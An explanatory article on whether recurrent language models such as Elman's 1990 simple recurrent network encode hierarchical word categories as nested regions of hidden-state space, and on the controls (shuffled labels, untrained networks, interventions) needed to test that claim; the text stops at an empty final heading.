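# Do trained recurrent language models encode hierarchical categories as nested regions of activation space?

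## What would nested regions of activation space be?

A recurrent language model is a neural network that reads text one word at a time and, after each word, updates a list of numbers called its hidden state. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman reported that a small network of this kind, trained only to predict the next word, had hidden states arranged like a classification of its vocabulary. Nouns occupied one part of the space of possible states and verbs another, and inside the noun area there were smaller areas for animals, foods and single words. Researchers have since looked for similar arrangements in much larger models. They disagree about how much such an arrangement means, partly because the same description is used for several different geometrical facts, some of which hold even for random numbers.

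In next-word prediction, the network receives a word and assigns a likelihood to every word that might follow. *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) uses a miniature language in which *plate* is a good guess after *woman smash* but *think* is not. Training compares each guess with the word that actually comes next and adjusts the network's connection strengths to reduce the error, without ever giving the network a list of nouns.

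The hidden state after the word at position t is

h_t = f(W h_(t−1) + U x_t)

where x_t is the vector for the current word, h_(t−1) is the hidden state that the previous word left behind, and W and U are tables of connection strengths. The function f squashes each resulting number, in Elman's networks into the range between 0 and 1. (The full rule, which Elman, in *Language as a dynamical system* (1995), writes out, also adds a constant for each unit.) A further table, V, turns h_t into the prediction. Elman called this architecture a simple recurrent network. Since h_(t−1) depends on h_(t−2) in the same way, and so on back, h_t carries traces of earlier words, and the same word leaves a somewhat different hidden state in each context. A word as an item of vocabulary is a type; one occurrence of it in a particular context is a token.

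Activation space has one dimension for each hidden unit, so in a network with 150 hidden units every hidden state is a point in 150 dimensions. A local code uses a separate unit for each item, while a distributed representation codes each item as a pattern over many units, each of which helps code many items. Elman gave his network each word as a local code, a single 1 among zeros, so all the input words were equally far apart. Any grouping among the hidden states therefore had to come from the network and the order of the words, not from the input codes.

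### Regions and containment

A category tree is a classification in which each category lies wholly inside one broader category, as dog does in animal and animal in noun. To speak of nested regions is to assign to each category c in such a tree a region R_c of activation space, so that:

- every hidden state that a member of c produces lies in R_c;
- if c is a child of p, then R_c lies inside R_p;
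- the regions of two siblings do not overlap;
- the hidden states of words outside c lie outside R_c.

For example, six words on a line meet all four conditions if *cat* is at 0, *dog* at 1, *book* at 4, *rock* at 5, *see* at 12 and *chase* at 13. The nouns span 0 to 5 and the verbs span 12 to 13. Within the nouns, the animals span 0 to 1 and the objects span 4 to 5.

The second condition, containment, tests nothing if the analyst draws each region as the smallest convex shape around its members (on a line, the shortest interval that covers them). The shape around some of the points always lies inside the shape around all of them, so containment holds for any category and its subcategory. For example, "words with a c in them" here means *cat*, *rock* and *chase*, and its subcategory "words that begin with c" means *cat* and *chase*. The subcategory's region lies inside the parent's, but both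 regions run from 0 to 13 and include the whole vocabulary, so they fail to exclude non-members. Evidence can come from testing the exclusion of non-members and the separation of siblings.

Some models build containment into their representations. A box embedding represents each concept as a box with sides parallel to the axes, defined by two corners. Dog counts as a kind of animal when the dog box lies inside the animal box. In every dimension, its lower corner is then at least as high as the animal box's lower corner, and its upper corner is no higher than the animal box's upper corner. Training moves the corners until the boxes agree with known facts of this kind. A recurrent network has only points, and the analyst draws any boundary around them.

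Geometry alone therefore cannot show whether a region matters to the network. The hidden state affects later computation only through V, which produces the prediction, and W, which feeds into the next hidden state. If animals and objects differ only along a direction that V and W both map to zero, their regions are distinct, but the difference has no effect on the prediction or the next hidden state. So a fifth condition is that later computation must distinguish the two sides of the boundary and treat states on the same side alike in the ways the category requires.

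Elman stated the claim more strictly in some places than in others. He wrote that all the tokens of *John* fall in a bounded region which "contains no other vectors", which is the strictest form of the exclusion condition. He also called the hierarchy soft. Nouns lay very far from verbs, but *sandwich*, *cookie* and *bread* lay not very far from *car*, *book* and *rock*, and he could imagine contexts in which tokens of one word overlapped with tokens of another. It therefore makes sense to count how many real hidden states fall on the wrong side of a boundary, because a single one does not refute the claim.

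### Three claims under one description

A category tree defines its own distances: two words are as far apart as the smallest category that holds them both is broad. *Cat* and *dog* meet already at animal, whereas *cat* and *see* meet only at word. Distances of this kind obey a rule stricter than the ordinary triangle inequality, which Murtagh and Contreras (2011), in *Methods of Hierarchical Clustering*, give as

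d(i, j) ≤ max{d(i, k), d(k, j)}

This rule means that in every triangle the two longest sides are equal. "Nested regions" can mean that the distances between hidden states come close to this pattern. The six words roughly fit it. *Cat* is 12 from *see* and *dog* is 11 from *see*, while in a perfect tree the two distances would be equal. Three separate points on a line can't satisfy the rule exactly, so this claim always has to be judged by how well the distances fit.

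A different claim is that the categories are separable at every level, meaning that for each parent, some flat boundary separates one child from its sibling. In the example, a cut at 8 separates nouns from verbs and a cut at 2.5 separates animals from objects. Categories can be separable without tree-like distances. For example, two categories could form parallel rows of points, each 100 units long and one unit apart. A straight line between the rows would separate them without error, even though every point is much closer to a point in the other row than to the far end of its own.

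The hidden states of trained recurrent networks can be separable by category without forming one cluster per category. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*, trained networks on artificial languages that a simple finite machine can recognise, so that the correct machine state was known for every hidden state. Logistic regression, which used these correct states to draw flat boundaries, classified the sampled hidden states perfectly in 1,235 of 1,350 networks. K-means clustering, given the right number of groups but not the correct states, did so in 49 networks, and in 783 when allowed eight times as many groups. Another clustering method, mean shift, scored perfectly in 1,331 networks at its finest setting, but it made up to 1,500 clusters. Muškardin and colleagues point out that clusters so small hardly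 group anything and make a high score trivial.

The most demanding claim is that each level of the tree refines its parent along new directions. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) proposed a precise form of this claim for transformers, the architecture of current large models. It represents a category such as animal by a vector and requires the step from animal to bird to be at right angles to the animal vector. For example, if animal is (2, 0) and bird is (2, 1), the step from animal to bird is (0, 1), and its dot product with (2, 0) is zero. If fish is (2, −1), moving from bird to fish changes the second coordinate and leaves the first, which measures being an animal, at 2. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) describes this geometry as one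 in which a child category keeps its parent's component and adds an orthogonal refinement.

The six words on the line fail this completely because every distinction uses the same direction, yet they have nearly tree-like distances and clean boundaries at both levels. Evidence for one of these claims is therefore not evidence for the next, and a clustering tree is evidence only about distances. Elman made this point in a footnote. If a tree splits animate nouns into human and non-human, and each of those into large and small, it cannot show whether large humans differ from small humans along the same axis as large animals differ from small ones. If they do, then "large" is a region that cuts across "human", and the space has crossing regions that no single tree can show.

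### Drawing a clustering tree

The diagrams that made nested regions famous come from agglomerative hierarchical clustering. The procedure starts with every point as its own cluster, then repeatedly joins the two closest clusters until one remains. With n points, this takes n − 1 joins, and no join is undone. The analyst has to choose a linkage, which defines the distance between clusters of several points. Tibshirani (2013), in *Clustering 2*, calls this choice the catch of the method. Single linkage uses the distance between the two nearest points, one from each cluster.

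On the six words, single linkage first joins *cat* with *dog*, *book* with *rock*, and *see* with *chase*, each at a distance of 1. It then joins the animals and the objects into a noun cluster at a distance of 3, the gap between their closest members, *dog* and *book*, at positions 1 and 4. Finally, it joins the nouns and the verbs at 7, the gap between *rock* and *see*. The diagram draws each join at a height equal to its distance, so it resembles a small grammar, with three forks at 1, one at 3 and a root at 7.

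Single linkage also builds a complete tree from six points with no grouping behind them, at 0, 2, 5, 6, 10 and 16. It joins 5 with 6, then 0 with 2, then those two pairs, then adds 10 and finally 16, with forks at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The procedure produces a tree whether or not there is a hierarchy, even from random points, because it stops only when everything is in one cluster. The tree can also depend on the linkage. Complete linkage, which defines the distance between clusters as the distance between their farthest members, joins the pair 5 and 6 with 10 before joining it with 0 and 2. For the six words, the same change of linkage moves the upper forks from 3 and 7 to 5 and 13 but leaves the groups as they were. A grouping that survives a change of linkage deserves more trust, but its survival is far from proof.

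### The tests and their limits

The usual check on a clustering tree is the cophenetic correlation. This is the ordinary correlation, across all pairs of points, between the actual distance between two points and the height at which the tree first joins them. The closer it is to 1, the more faithfully the tree reproduces the distances. A worked example in PRIMER-e's *Cophenetic correlation*, a help page for statistical software, gives 0.958. Under single linkage, the correlation is 0.92 for the six words and 0.82 for the six ungrouped points, so the number means little without a baseline from data that have no hierarchy. It also compares the points with a tree the algorithm made from those same points. To test whether a network encodes nouns and verbs as categories, and not only whether its activations fit some tree, one must fix the category tree beforehand and correlate the distances with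 that.

Separability has a worse problem in high dimensions, because a hyperplane can split n points in any way once the dimension reaches n − 1, provided the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). A hyperplane is the flat boundary that generalises a line in the plane, and it consists of the points h for which a·h + b = 0. If each point has an arbitrary label of +1 or −1, a hyperplane splits the points by label when a·h_i + b equals the label of every point i. In d dimensions, this gives n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, which are the d entries of a plus b. For points in general position, the equations are independent and have a solution whenever d + 1 is at least n. In the plane, for example, a line can separate any corner of a triangle from the other two, but no line can separate one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other pair.

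Elman's network had 29 words and 150 hidden units. If he had looked for a flat boundary between the average states of nouns and those of verbs, he would almost certainly have found one, but the same is true for any two groups of words chosen at random.

Using individual tokens instead of word averages helps only a little, even though there were more than 27,000 tokens, far too many for the guarantee to apply. If the tokens of each word sit close to the word's average, a boundary that separates the averages will often separate the tokens too, even when a coin toss assigned the words to groups. Holding back some tokens of each word and testing the boundary on them does not solve this problem, because the held-back tokens of *dog* lie close to the ones used to fit the boundary. A stricter test holds back whole words. One fits the boundary between animals and foods without *dog* and *bread*,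 then checks which side each falls on. If the grouping were arbitrary, the boundary would do no better than chance on the held-back words. In a vocabulary of 29 words, however, some categories have so few members that a single error changes the score substantially.

Shuffling the labels is a routine control for chance results. The analyst randomly reassigns the category names among the words, keeping the shape of the tree, then repeats the whole analysis over many shuffles and counts how often the shuffled labels do as well as the real ones. All tokens of a word must get the same shuffled label. Shuffling the labels token by token would break up the clusters formed by each word's tokens as well as the categories, and the real labels would then do better only because tokens of the same word resemble each other.

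Shuffling shows that the categories match something in the hidden states, but not that training put it there. The untrained control therefore repeats the analysis on a network with random weights, whose hidden states already have some structure. Every token of *dog* adds the same term U x_t to the hidden state, whatever U is, and words that tend to follow the same words also receive similar contributions from W h_(t−1).

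*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) repeated Park and colleagues' analysis with nonsense categories and then with random, untrained word vectors, and the same right angles appeared. This is partly a result of arithmetic. If three vectors of length 1 are at right angles to each other and their average stands for a parent category, the dot product of the average with any one of the three is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself. The step from parent to child is therefore at right angles to the parent, whichever three words are chosen. Random vectors in high dimensions are also close to being at right angles anyway, because the cosine of the angle between two of them averages zero, with a standard deviation of one over the square root of the dimension, or about 0.02 in the 2,048 dimensions of the model examined. The analysis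 also rescaled the space in a way that pushes word vectors further towards right angles. Refinement along new directions is still a coherent claim, but a right angle by itself is poor evidence for it.

None of these controls tests the condition that later computation respects the boundary. Testing it requires changing a hidden state, letting the network continue from the altered state, and checking what it predicts. In Elman's miniature language, people and cats can both begin a sentence, and both can eat or chase, but only people think or sleep. An experimenter could shift the state after a sentence-initial *cat* into the region for humans. If the regions affect predictions as the tree suggests, *think* and *sleep* should become likely next words, while the total probability of a verb should not change. Nava and Wyart describe the same requirement for large models, where steering from bird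 to fish should change the kind of animal without changing the probability that it is an animal.

An intervention can also mislead, because a large enough shift moves the network's state into a part of activation space that no sentence reaches. Its predictions there are little evidence of how it handles ordinary text. The experimenter can guard against this by keeping the altered state close to states that real sentences produce, and by trying shifts of the same length in random directions. If the random shifts change the predictions just as much, crossing the boundary between cats and people did not cause the change.

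## What did Elman's word-prediction network show?

Elman wrote a program to generate sentences in a miniature language of 29 words (18 nouns and 11 verbs). Each word belonged to one or more classes, such as human nouns, foods or verbs of perception, and sentence templates set out which classes could combine. One template was a human noun, then *eat*, then a food, which gives *woman eat cookie*. In others, humans think or sleep, people and animals move or move things, and aggressors (*dragon*, *monster* and *lion*) eat people, animals or food. The program picked a template at random 10,000 times and filled each slot with a random word from the right class.

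The sentences had no articles, word endings or punctuation, and Elman joined them into one stream. Every sentence was a noun followed by a verb, sometimes with a second noun at the end. The word after a verb was therefore always a noun, either the verb's object or the start of the next sentence, and nothing in the stream marked which it was.

The published figures don't quite agree. The text gives 13 word classes and 15 templates, while the tables list 12 and 16, and the length of the stream appears as 27,354, 27,454 and 27,534 words. These discrepancies are harmless, since 10,000 sentences drawn from sixteen equally likely templates, four with two words and twelve with three, would contain about 27,500 words. The templates allow only about 800 different sentences, even on the broadest reading of the word classes, so most of them would appear more than once in 10,000 random draws. Elman measured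 the network's predictions on the same stream he had trained it on, but new sentences from the generator would mostly have repeated ones in that stream.

Each word had a local code with 31 places, two of them spare for later experiments, so the network had 31 input and 31 output units. It also had 150 hidden units. A further 150 units held a copy of the previous hidden state. Training went through the whole stream six times.

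Elman's training method treated the copied hidden state as a fixed input. It could improve how the network used that state, but it did not trace errors further back to change how the network had formed it. Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured the effect of this limitation on a task in which a network had to repeat a random string of bits one step late. A network that always answers 0.5 has a mean squared error of 0.25. The best result with Elman's method was 0.097, from a network with four hidden units. When training traced errors back through five steps, a network with only two hidden units reached 0.001. Sentences are easier for Elman's method than random bits because an earlier word often helps to predict several later ones, so the network can learn to keep information about it. Chater and Conkey gave this as the reason the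 method had worked on small grammars.

### How well the network predicted

After training, the network's error on the actual next words was 0.88, compared with 1.0 for a network with all its output units turned off. Much of this error is unavoidable because more than one word can come next. If four words are equally likely, the best possible output is 0.25 for each. Only one of them occurs, so the sum of the squared differences is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. With ten equally likely words, it is 0.9. Even a network that output the exact probability of every word would therefore score only a little better than one with its outputs off.

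Elman compared the network's output with the probability of each possible next word, rather than with the actual next word. To estimate these probabilities, he took all the sentences in the stream that were identical up to a given point and counted which words followed. Measured against them, the network's output had an error of 0.053. He also measured the cosine of the angle between the output and probability vectors. The cosine is 1 when the outputs are proportional to the probabilities, even if the outputs don't add up to one. The mean cosine was 0.916, with a standard deviation of 0.123.

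The cosine is more informative than the error of 0.053, because most of the true probabilities are zero and an output of all zeros can also come close to them. When ten words are equally likely, such an output has a root-mean-square error of only 0.057 if the average is taken over the 31 output units. Whether 0.053 is impressive depends on whether Elman averaged this way, which his figures leave unclear. (He gives a score of 1.0 for a network with every unit off, which would be 0.18 if he had.) The cosine doesn't have this problem. When four nouns are equally likely, a network that gave equal weight to all 29 words would have a cosine of 0.37, and one that gave equal weight to every noun and none to other words would have 0.47. To average 0.916, the network must have learned which kinds of noun and verb go together.

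Elman reasoned that if the network predicted words by learning word classes, rather than by memorising the sequence, those classes should be visible in its hidden states.

### The tree

Elman froze the connections, ran the stream through the network again and saved the hidden state after every word. He then averaged each word's states over all its contexts. This gave 29 points in 150 dimensions, one for each distinct word, which he grouped by hierarchical clustering. He averaged largely for practical reasons, since more than 27,000 hidden states make about 377 million pairs and would have produced a tree too large to print on a page.

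The main divisions of the tree, with the word labels from Elman's diagram, were:

- Verbs: *smell, move, see, think, exist, sleep, break, smash, like, chase, eat*
- Nouns
  - Animate
    - Human: *woman, girl, man, boy*
    - Small animals: *mouse, cat, dog*
    - Large animals: *monster, lion, dragon*
  - Inanimate
    - Food: *sandwich, cookie, bread*
    - Breakable: *plate, glass*
    - Other: *car, book, rock*

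The small and large animals joined each other first, then joined the humans. The "other" objects were things that could move or break without anyone acting on them, as in *rock move*.

The noun half matches the generator's classes very closely. "Large" is Elman's own label, because the stream contained no information about size. The generator set *dragon*, *monster* and *lion* apart by having them eat people and other animals and smash things, which mice and cats did not do.

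The verb half of the tree is less tidy. Elman described three groups: verbs that need an object, verbs that never take one, and verbs for which it is optional. No cluster in the tree corresponds to the third group. In the templates, only *move* and *break* appear both with and without an object, and in the tree they are separated by *think*, *exist* and *sleep*, which never take one. A cluster in such a diagram is always an unbroken run of neighbours, so any cluster that contains *move* and *break* also contains those three verbs.

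Even so, the match with grammar is far too good to be luck. A shuffled-label control, which keeps the shape of the tree and assigns the 29 words to its ends at random, can be calculated directly. All 11 verbs would land in the 11-word branch about once in 35 million assignments. When they did, the 10 animate nouns would all land in their own branch once in 43,758.

Any evidence about categories in the averaged states comes from the distances between them. A flat boundary between the averaged nouns and verbs would have added no further evidence, because 29 points in 150 dimensions can almost always be split into any two groups this way.

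Elman nevertheless wrote that nearby states in activation space form classes, and that higher-level categories correspond to larger, more general regions. He added that the boundaries were soft in places and that the network had no information about what its categories referred to, such as animals or food, because it had access only to the order of the words. The psychologist Jay McClelland compared the task to learning a language by listening to the radio.

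By 1995 Elman had built a theory of the lexicon, a speaker's knowledge of individual words, around these regions. He proposed that the network's lexicon was the structure of its state space, and that a word is an input that pushes the network from one state to another. Traditional accounts instead treat the lexicon as something like a dictionary, from which the mind retrieves an entry and passes it to the rules of grammar. In Elman's account, *dragon* pushes the network into the region for nouns, within that into the subregion for animate things, and within that into an area for *dragon*, *monster* and *lion*, which is distinct from the one for *mouse*, *cat* and *dog*. He thought it more accurate to call the state after *dragon* the result of processing the word than a representation of it.

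This goes beyond the tree. If *dragon* puts the network inside the animate region, every token of *dragon* should lie there, but the tree contains only one average point per word and does not show where a region ends. The 1995 chapter drew on the 1990 experiment and added no new measurement on this question. The tree is still a standard citation. *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* (2019) reprints it as evidence that the network's representations captured the distinction between nouns and verbs, and interpretable subcategories.

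### Plate's objection

A footnote in the 1990 paper contains the most serious criticism of the tree. Tony Plate had pointed out to Elman that averaging the hidden states could produce such groupings even in a network that had learned nothing. Each hidden state depends heavily on the words before it, and words of the same category tend to follow the same words, so their average states will be alike whatever the connection strengths.

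Suppose a state's position along one direction in an untrained network is 1 if the previous word was a noun and 0 if it was a verb. In the templates, every verb follows a noun, so every verb averages 1. A noun used as an object follows a verb and gets 0. A noun at the start of a sentence follows the last word of the previous sentence, which is a noun three times out of four. So a noun that only began sentences would average 0.75, and one that also served as an object would average less.

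All 11 verbs are then at 1 and all 18 nouns are at 0.75 or below, which is a clean division between the parts of speech. It exists only in the averages. Three quarters of the individual nouns that begin a sentence are at exactly the same position as the verbs. The same reasoning extends to finer categories. *Bread* and *cookie* follow the same words equally often, so their contexts contribute almost the same average, while the contexts of *man* contribute a different one. (The invented word *zog*, which Elman substituted for *man* after training, took *man*'s place in the tree without any further learning, as one would expect if context does much of the work.)

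The footnote also proposed clustering the individual tokens to check that tokens of one word are always closer to each other than to tokens of other words. Elman reported doing this with all 27,454 hidden states. The tree was too large to print, but he wrote that the numerical results indicated the same tree as before, except that each word's branch divided into the word's individual occurrences. No token of any word appeared in another word's branch.

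If this is right, each average stood for a real group of states, and the network kept 29 such groups apart while the states within each group also varied with context. The branches for *boy* and *girl* even divided in similar ways. This is good evidence that each word has its own region, but a branch containing only one word's tokens is a weaker result than the footnote asked for. For example, if tokens of *dog* lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line and tokens of *cat* at 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5, single linkage puts each word in its own branch, yet the *dog* at 3 is closer to the nearest *cat* than to the *dog* at 0. Elman did not name the linkage he used, but in the 1995 chapter he described the result in the stronger form, with all tokens of a word more similar to one another than to any other word.

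Word clusters can also appear without training, because every token of *boy* receives the same contribution from the input. If the input connections are strong compared with the recurrent ones, tokens will group by word even when all the connections are random. So the token analysis shows that the groups aren't a product of averaging, but it doesn't show that they depend on learning.

The case for categories is weaker still. The check in the footnote tests only whether tokens of *dog* stay with other tokens of *dog*, not whether they lie closer to *cat* than to *bread*. On that point, Elman states only that the upper part of the large tree was the same, without giving a diagram or a number such as a cophenetic correlation. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but the upper part could still come from context. With random input connections to 150 hidden units, the contributions of the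 29 words are all about equally far apart, with distances that typically vary by only about 6 per cent. A fairly small contribution from the preceding words could then decide which words join first, and it would join the ones that occur in similar places.

A comparison with an untrained network could settle this, but Elman did not report one for this experiment. His evidence therefore establishes that a trained network's hidden states reflect the grammar in a hierarchical pattern of distances. It does not show how much of that pattern came from the six passes of training.

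### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Chater and Conkey repeated the experiment two years later, with the same 29 words and 150 hidden units, and got a worse tree. When they averaged the states by current word, as Elman had, nouns and verbs separated poorly and some of the finer classes were mixed up. Their network also seemed to predict less well, with an error of 0.2 against the true probabilities, compared with Elman's 0.05. But the two errors may not be on the same scale. Chater and Conkey gave theirs "per pattern", which may mean that they summed over the output units instead of averaging, and summing would make the number more than five times as large. They suggested that their results might differ from Elman's because their input codes had one unit per word, but the codes in the 1990 paper did too, so this can't be the explanation.

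They then built a tree directly from the word stream, without a network. For each word, they counted how often every other word came next, and they clustered the words by these frequencies. The result was very similar to their network's tree and, by their account, of similar quality. They concluded that the hidden states had successfully captured the statistics of the sequences and that the tree's limits came from the data.

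The templates suggest why nouns and verbs would mix in such a tree. *Glass* ends its sentence at least nine times out of ten, because it is usually the object of a verb and rarely the subject. *Sleep* always ends its sentence. The next word in the stream is therefore nearly always the first noun of a new sentence, so the noun *glass* and the verb *sleep* lead to almost the same predictions. The words before them differ, since *glass* usually follows a verb and *sleep* always follows a noun.

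If the network's hidden states held only what was needed to predict the next word, *glass* and *sleep* would probably not be far apart. The clean division between nouns and verbs in Elman's 1990 tree must therefore come partly from the other information in those states, which is the identity of the current word and traces of the words before it. The input codes don't group words in any way, so they can't produce the division by themselves. The preceding words are a likely source, and the one Plate warned about. Training may well have strengthened their effect, but we can't tell from the tree by how much.

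Chater and Conkey got much better trees with two other methods. One clustered the change in the hidden state that each word caused. The other averaged the hidden states by the word that came next, so the point for *bread* was the average of all the states just before *bread*. Nouns then separated from verbs, and the different kinds of noun separated very well. This may suggest that the network's categories reflect its predictions, with a region representing "a food is due" more than "that was a food". This interpretation is appealing because the output connections have to compute the prediction of the next word from the current state.

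But averaging states by the next word is even more open to Plate's objection than Elman's method. The network computes the state before *man* without having seen *man*. Since the generator treats *man* and *woman* alike, the two words follow the same contexts equally often, so the average states before them must be nearly identical in any network, trained or untrained. The good clusters therefore come from how the words were sampled and are not evidence about what the network learned.

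The same classes can be recovered without a network. Zhang, in *A Faster Structured-Tag Word-Classification Method*, generated text from a reconstruction of the 1990 grammar and repeatedly split the vocabulary in two, using only the frequencies of adjacent word pairs. (The reconstruction lists *break* as a food, apparently because of a misprint in the published table.) With 10,000 sentences, all runs but one had no reported errors. The exception grouped *smash* with the nouns and *plate* and *glass* with the verbs. With 1,000 sentences, errors were common. Zhang judged the network's clustering poor by comparison, which seems harsh for the nouns but fair for the verbs.

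Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, took statistical results of this kind as a reason to reconsider what the hidden-state trees implied. Such trees had seemed to link networks of simple units to the symbols of traditional cognitive science. If counting neighbouring words yields the same categories, then finding them in a network is weaker evidence that the network has formed anything like a symbol. The categories may still be present, since we would expect a network that learned to predict from those statistics to reflect them. The small artificial language does not fully explain the result either, because Huebner and Willits (2018), in *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences*, also found signs of a hierarchy when they trained the same architecture on about five million words of real speech to children.

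Chater and Conkey did not report an untrained control for their trees either. One would have been useful, because *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* found a surprising amount of clustering in recurrent networks with entirely random connections.

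## Do the clusters come from training or from recurrence?

An untrained recurrent network can have clusters within clusters because its update rule groups hidden states by the most recent input words. This effect doesn't depend on grammar or categories, and it can occur even in a network with a single hidden unit.

### Nesting by recent history

Suppose the state h is a number between 0 and 1 and the language has two words. Word a changes the state to 0.3h, and word b changes it to 0.3h + 0.7. (This leaves out the squashing function. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, describe predictors that use the same rule in more dimensions.)

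Whatever the state was before, word a puts it between 0 and 0.3, and word b puts it between 0.7 and 1. The previous word determines where in that range the state falls. If the last two words were "a a", the first a put the state between 0 and 0.3, so the second puts it between 0 and 0.09. If they were "b a", the b put it between 0.7 and 1, so the a puts it between 0.21 and 0.3. The region for b splits in the same way, and each piece splits again according to the word before those two. Single linkage on a long run of these states would produce an almost perfect tree, with its top fork at a height of about 0.4, the next forks at 0.12 and the next at 0.036.

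The same thing happens in a network with many units if its update is a contraction, meaning that it always brings two states closer together. Suppose the network reads the same word in two different states, g and h. The word contributes the same Ux to both, so before squashing the results differ by W(g − h). W can lengthen a vector by at most a factor s, its largest singular value, and the usual squashing function, the logistic, has a slope of at most 1/4. The new states g′ and h′ therefore satisfy

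|g′ − h′| ≤ c |g − h|, where c = s/4

If c is less than 1, each further word that the two histories share multiplies the bound by c. Two histories that share their last k words therefore produce states at most c^k times the width of the space apart, however different the earlier words were.

Researchers usually start training from small weights, which make c small. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1989), in *Encoding Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, drew their initial weights from the range −0.5 to 0.5. With three hidden units, W has nine entries, and s can't exceed the square root of the sum of their squares, which is at most 1.5. So c was at most 0.375 before training, and any two histories with the same last two letters produced states no farther apart than 0.14 times the width of the space.

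With 150 hidden units, as in Elman's network, the same range of weights would give an s of about 7, and the bound would no longer guarantee that differences between states shrink. But s describes only the direction that W stretches most. A typical difference between two states would still shrink to at most 0.88 of its length with each word, so the influence of older words would still fade, but more slowly.

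Contraction makes the regions small, but they would be nested without it. In any network, the states after "b a" lie inside the region for a, because every sequence that ends in "b a" also ends in a. Contraction alone does not keep the regions for a and b apart, because the two words' own contributions must also differ enough. *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tiňo and Hammer, 2003) gives a condition that guarantees separation, which is that the distance between any two words' contributions is greater than s times the width of the space. In the example, the contributions differ by 0.7 and s times the width is 0.3, so the condition holds. Regions can also stay apart without meeting this condition, since real hidden states fill only part of the space.

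All this nesting subdivides a word's region according to the words that came before it. The region for *dog* contains a smaller one for *dog* after *chase*, and that contains one for *dog* after *boy chase*. A category tree also has larger regions that group words, such as one that contains *dog* and *cat* but excludes *see*. States can nest perfectly by history without forming such regions. For example, suppose the state h becomes 0.2h after *dog*, 0.2h + 0.27 after *see*, 0.2h + 0.53 after *cat* and 0.2h + 0.8 after *chase*. Any interval that covers *dog* and *cat* then also covers *see*. Swapping the constants for *see* and *cat* would create a noun region and a verb region and leave the nesting by history intact.

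In Elman's network, the input connections U correspond to these constants. His input codes had nothing in common, so random input connections would not place *dog* nearer to *cat* than to *see*. Shared context could still make an untrained network appear to have categories, as Plate pointed out. Contraction limits how much of that context the network retains but doesn't remove it entirely.

### Clusters in networks that nobody trained

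The best-known argument that hidden-state clusters need not come from training is John Kolen's 1994 paper *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*. Kolen built a network with two hidden units, drew its weights at random from a normal distribution and never trained it. He fed it strings from the Reber grammar, a set of numbered nodes joined by lettered arrows. A walk from the start node to the end node spells out a string, such as TXS or PTVV. The untrained network's states after all strings of up to eight letters formed distinct clusters, one for each pair of final letters.

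In this grammar the last two letters always determine the current node, so an observer could label each clump with a node and conclude that the network had discovered the grammar. Kolen argued that clustering, the finding most often credited to the training of recurrent networks, was "a property independent of its training". In his view, training mostly adjusts the connections that read the hidden state. If several clumps may share a label, a random network's clumps can always be labeled correctly. Kolen also found clusters in another kind of random network, which has a separate recurrent weight matrix for each letter.

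Kolen was right that clusters alone are not evidence of learning, but training may still move them. Each output unit in a simple recurrent network divides the hidden space with a flat boundary, so the output layer can't use clusters in just any arrangement. Kolen wrote that the prediction task requires the network to arrange its clusters to suit that layer.

His own tree also shows that the random network did not group together the different endings that lead to the same node. Strings ending in *xs* and strings ending in *vv* have both reached the end node, but the tree puts *xs* beside *ts* and *ss*, which are at node 1, and *vv* among the other strings that end in *v*. The tree groups strings by their last letter, then by the letter before it.

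Clusters form even when the input has no grammar. Tiňo and Hammer fed random networks with five hidden units a sequence of 10,000 symbols, each drawn independently from four equally likely ones, so earlier symbols gave no information about the next. The states formed a fractal, a set whose parts resemble the whole at smaller and smaller scales. In the two-word example, 2^k intervals of length 0.3^k cover the possible states, which gives a fractal dimension of log 2 / log(1/0.3), or about 0.58 (a point has dimension 0 and a line 1). For the five-unit networks, Tiňo and Hammer calculated upper and lower bounds on the dimension from the weights and the variety of the input, and the measured dimensions fell between these bounds.

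Christiansen and Chater (1999), in *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance*, trained networks on small artificial languages with recursive sentences. They used discriminant analysis, which finds directions that separate labelled groups, and concluded that the hidden states had some useful organisation before training. They called this the architectural bias of recurrent networks and suggested comparing the states before and after training.

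Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková (2004), in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how well an untrained network's states could predict the next symbol. They ran a sequence through a frozen network with 16 hidden units, grouped the states into at most 300 clusters by k-means and counted which symbol came next after each cluster. They then used those counts, the only part of the model that was learned, to predict a new sequence.

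The comparison model is a variable-length Markov model. A Markov model counts what follows each recent run of symbols, and this version uses longer runs only where they change the prediction. Each predictor's score is its average surprise per symbol, which is 0 for perfect prediction and 1 for treating all four symbols as equally likely.

| Predictor | Laser measurements | Recursive language |
|---|---|---|
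| Best variable-length Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Counts on untrained states | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Trained network | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Counts on trained states | 0.14 | 0.51 |

The laser data were 10,000 changes in the intensity of a chaotic laser, sorted into four symbols. Recent symbols predict them well, and training improved the score only from 0.17 to 0.14. In the recursive language, each string begins with 1s and 2s, followed by a 3 for every 1 and a 4 for every 2 in reverse order, as in 1243. No fixed number of recent symbols is enough to predict these strings. The best possible score was 0.477. Compared with guessing that all symbols were equally likely, the predictor using untrained states closed about 61 per cent of the gap to that score, and the trained network closed about 92 per cent.

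These results partly address Kolen's objection, since they show that clusters in an untrained network can carry information about what comes next. Tiňo and colleagues concluded that measuring how much a network has learned requires comparing it with both a Markov model and its own untrained states. Sentences in Elman's miniature language have only two or three words, so predicting them requires little memory, more like the laser data than the recursive language. A high prediction score on this language would therefore be weak evidence that training had reorganised the hidden states.

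### Regions as the states of a grammar

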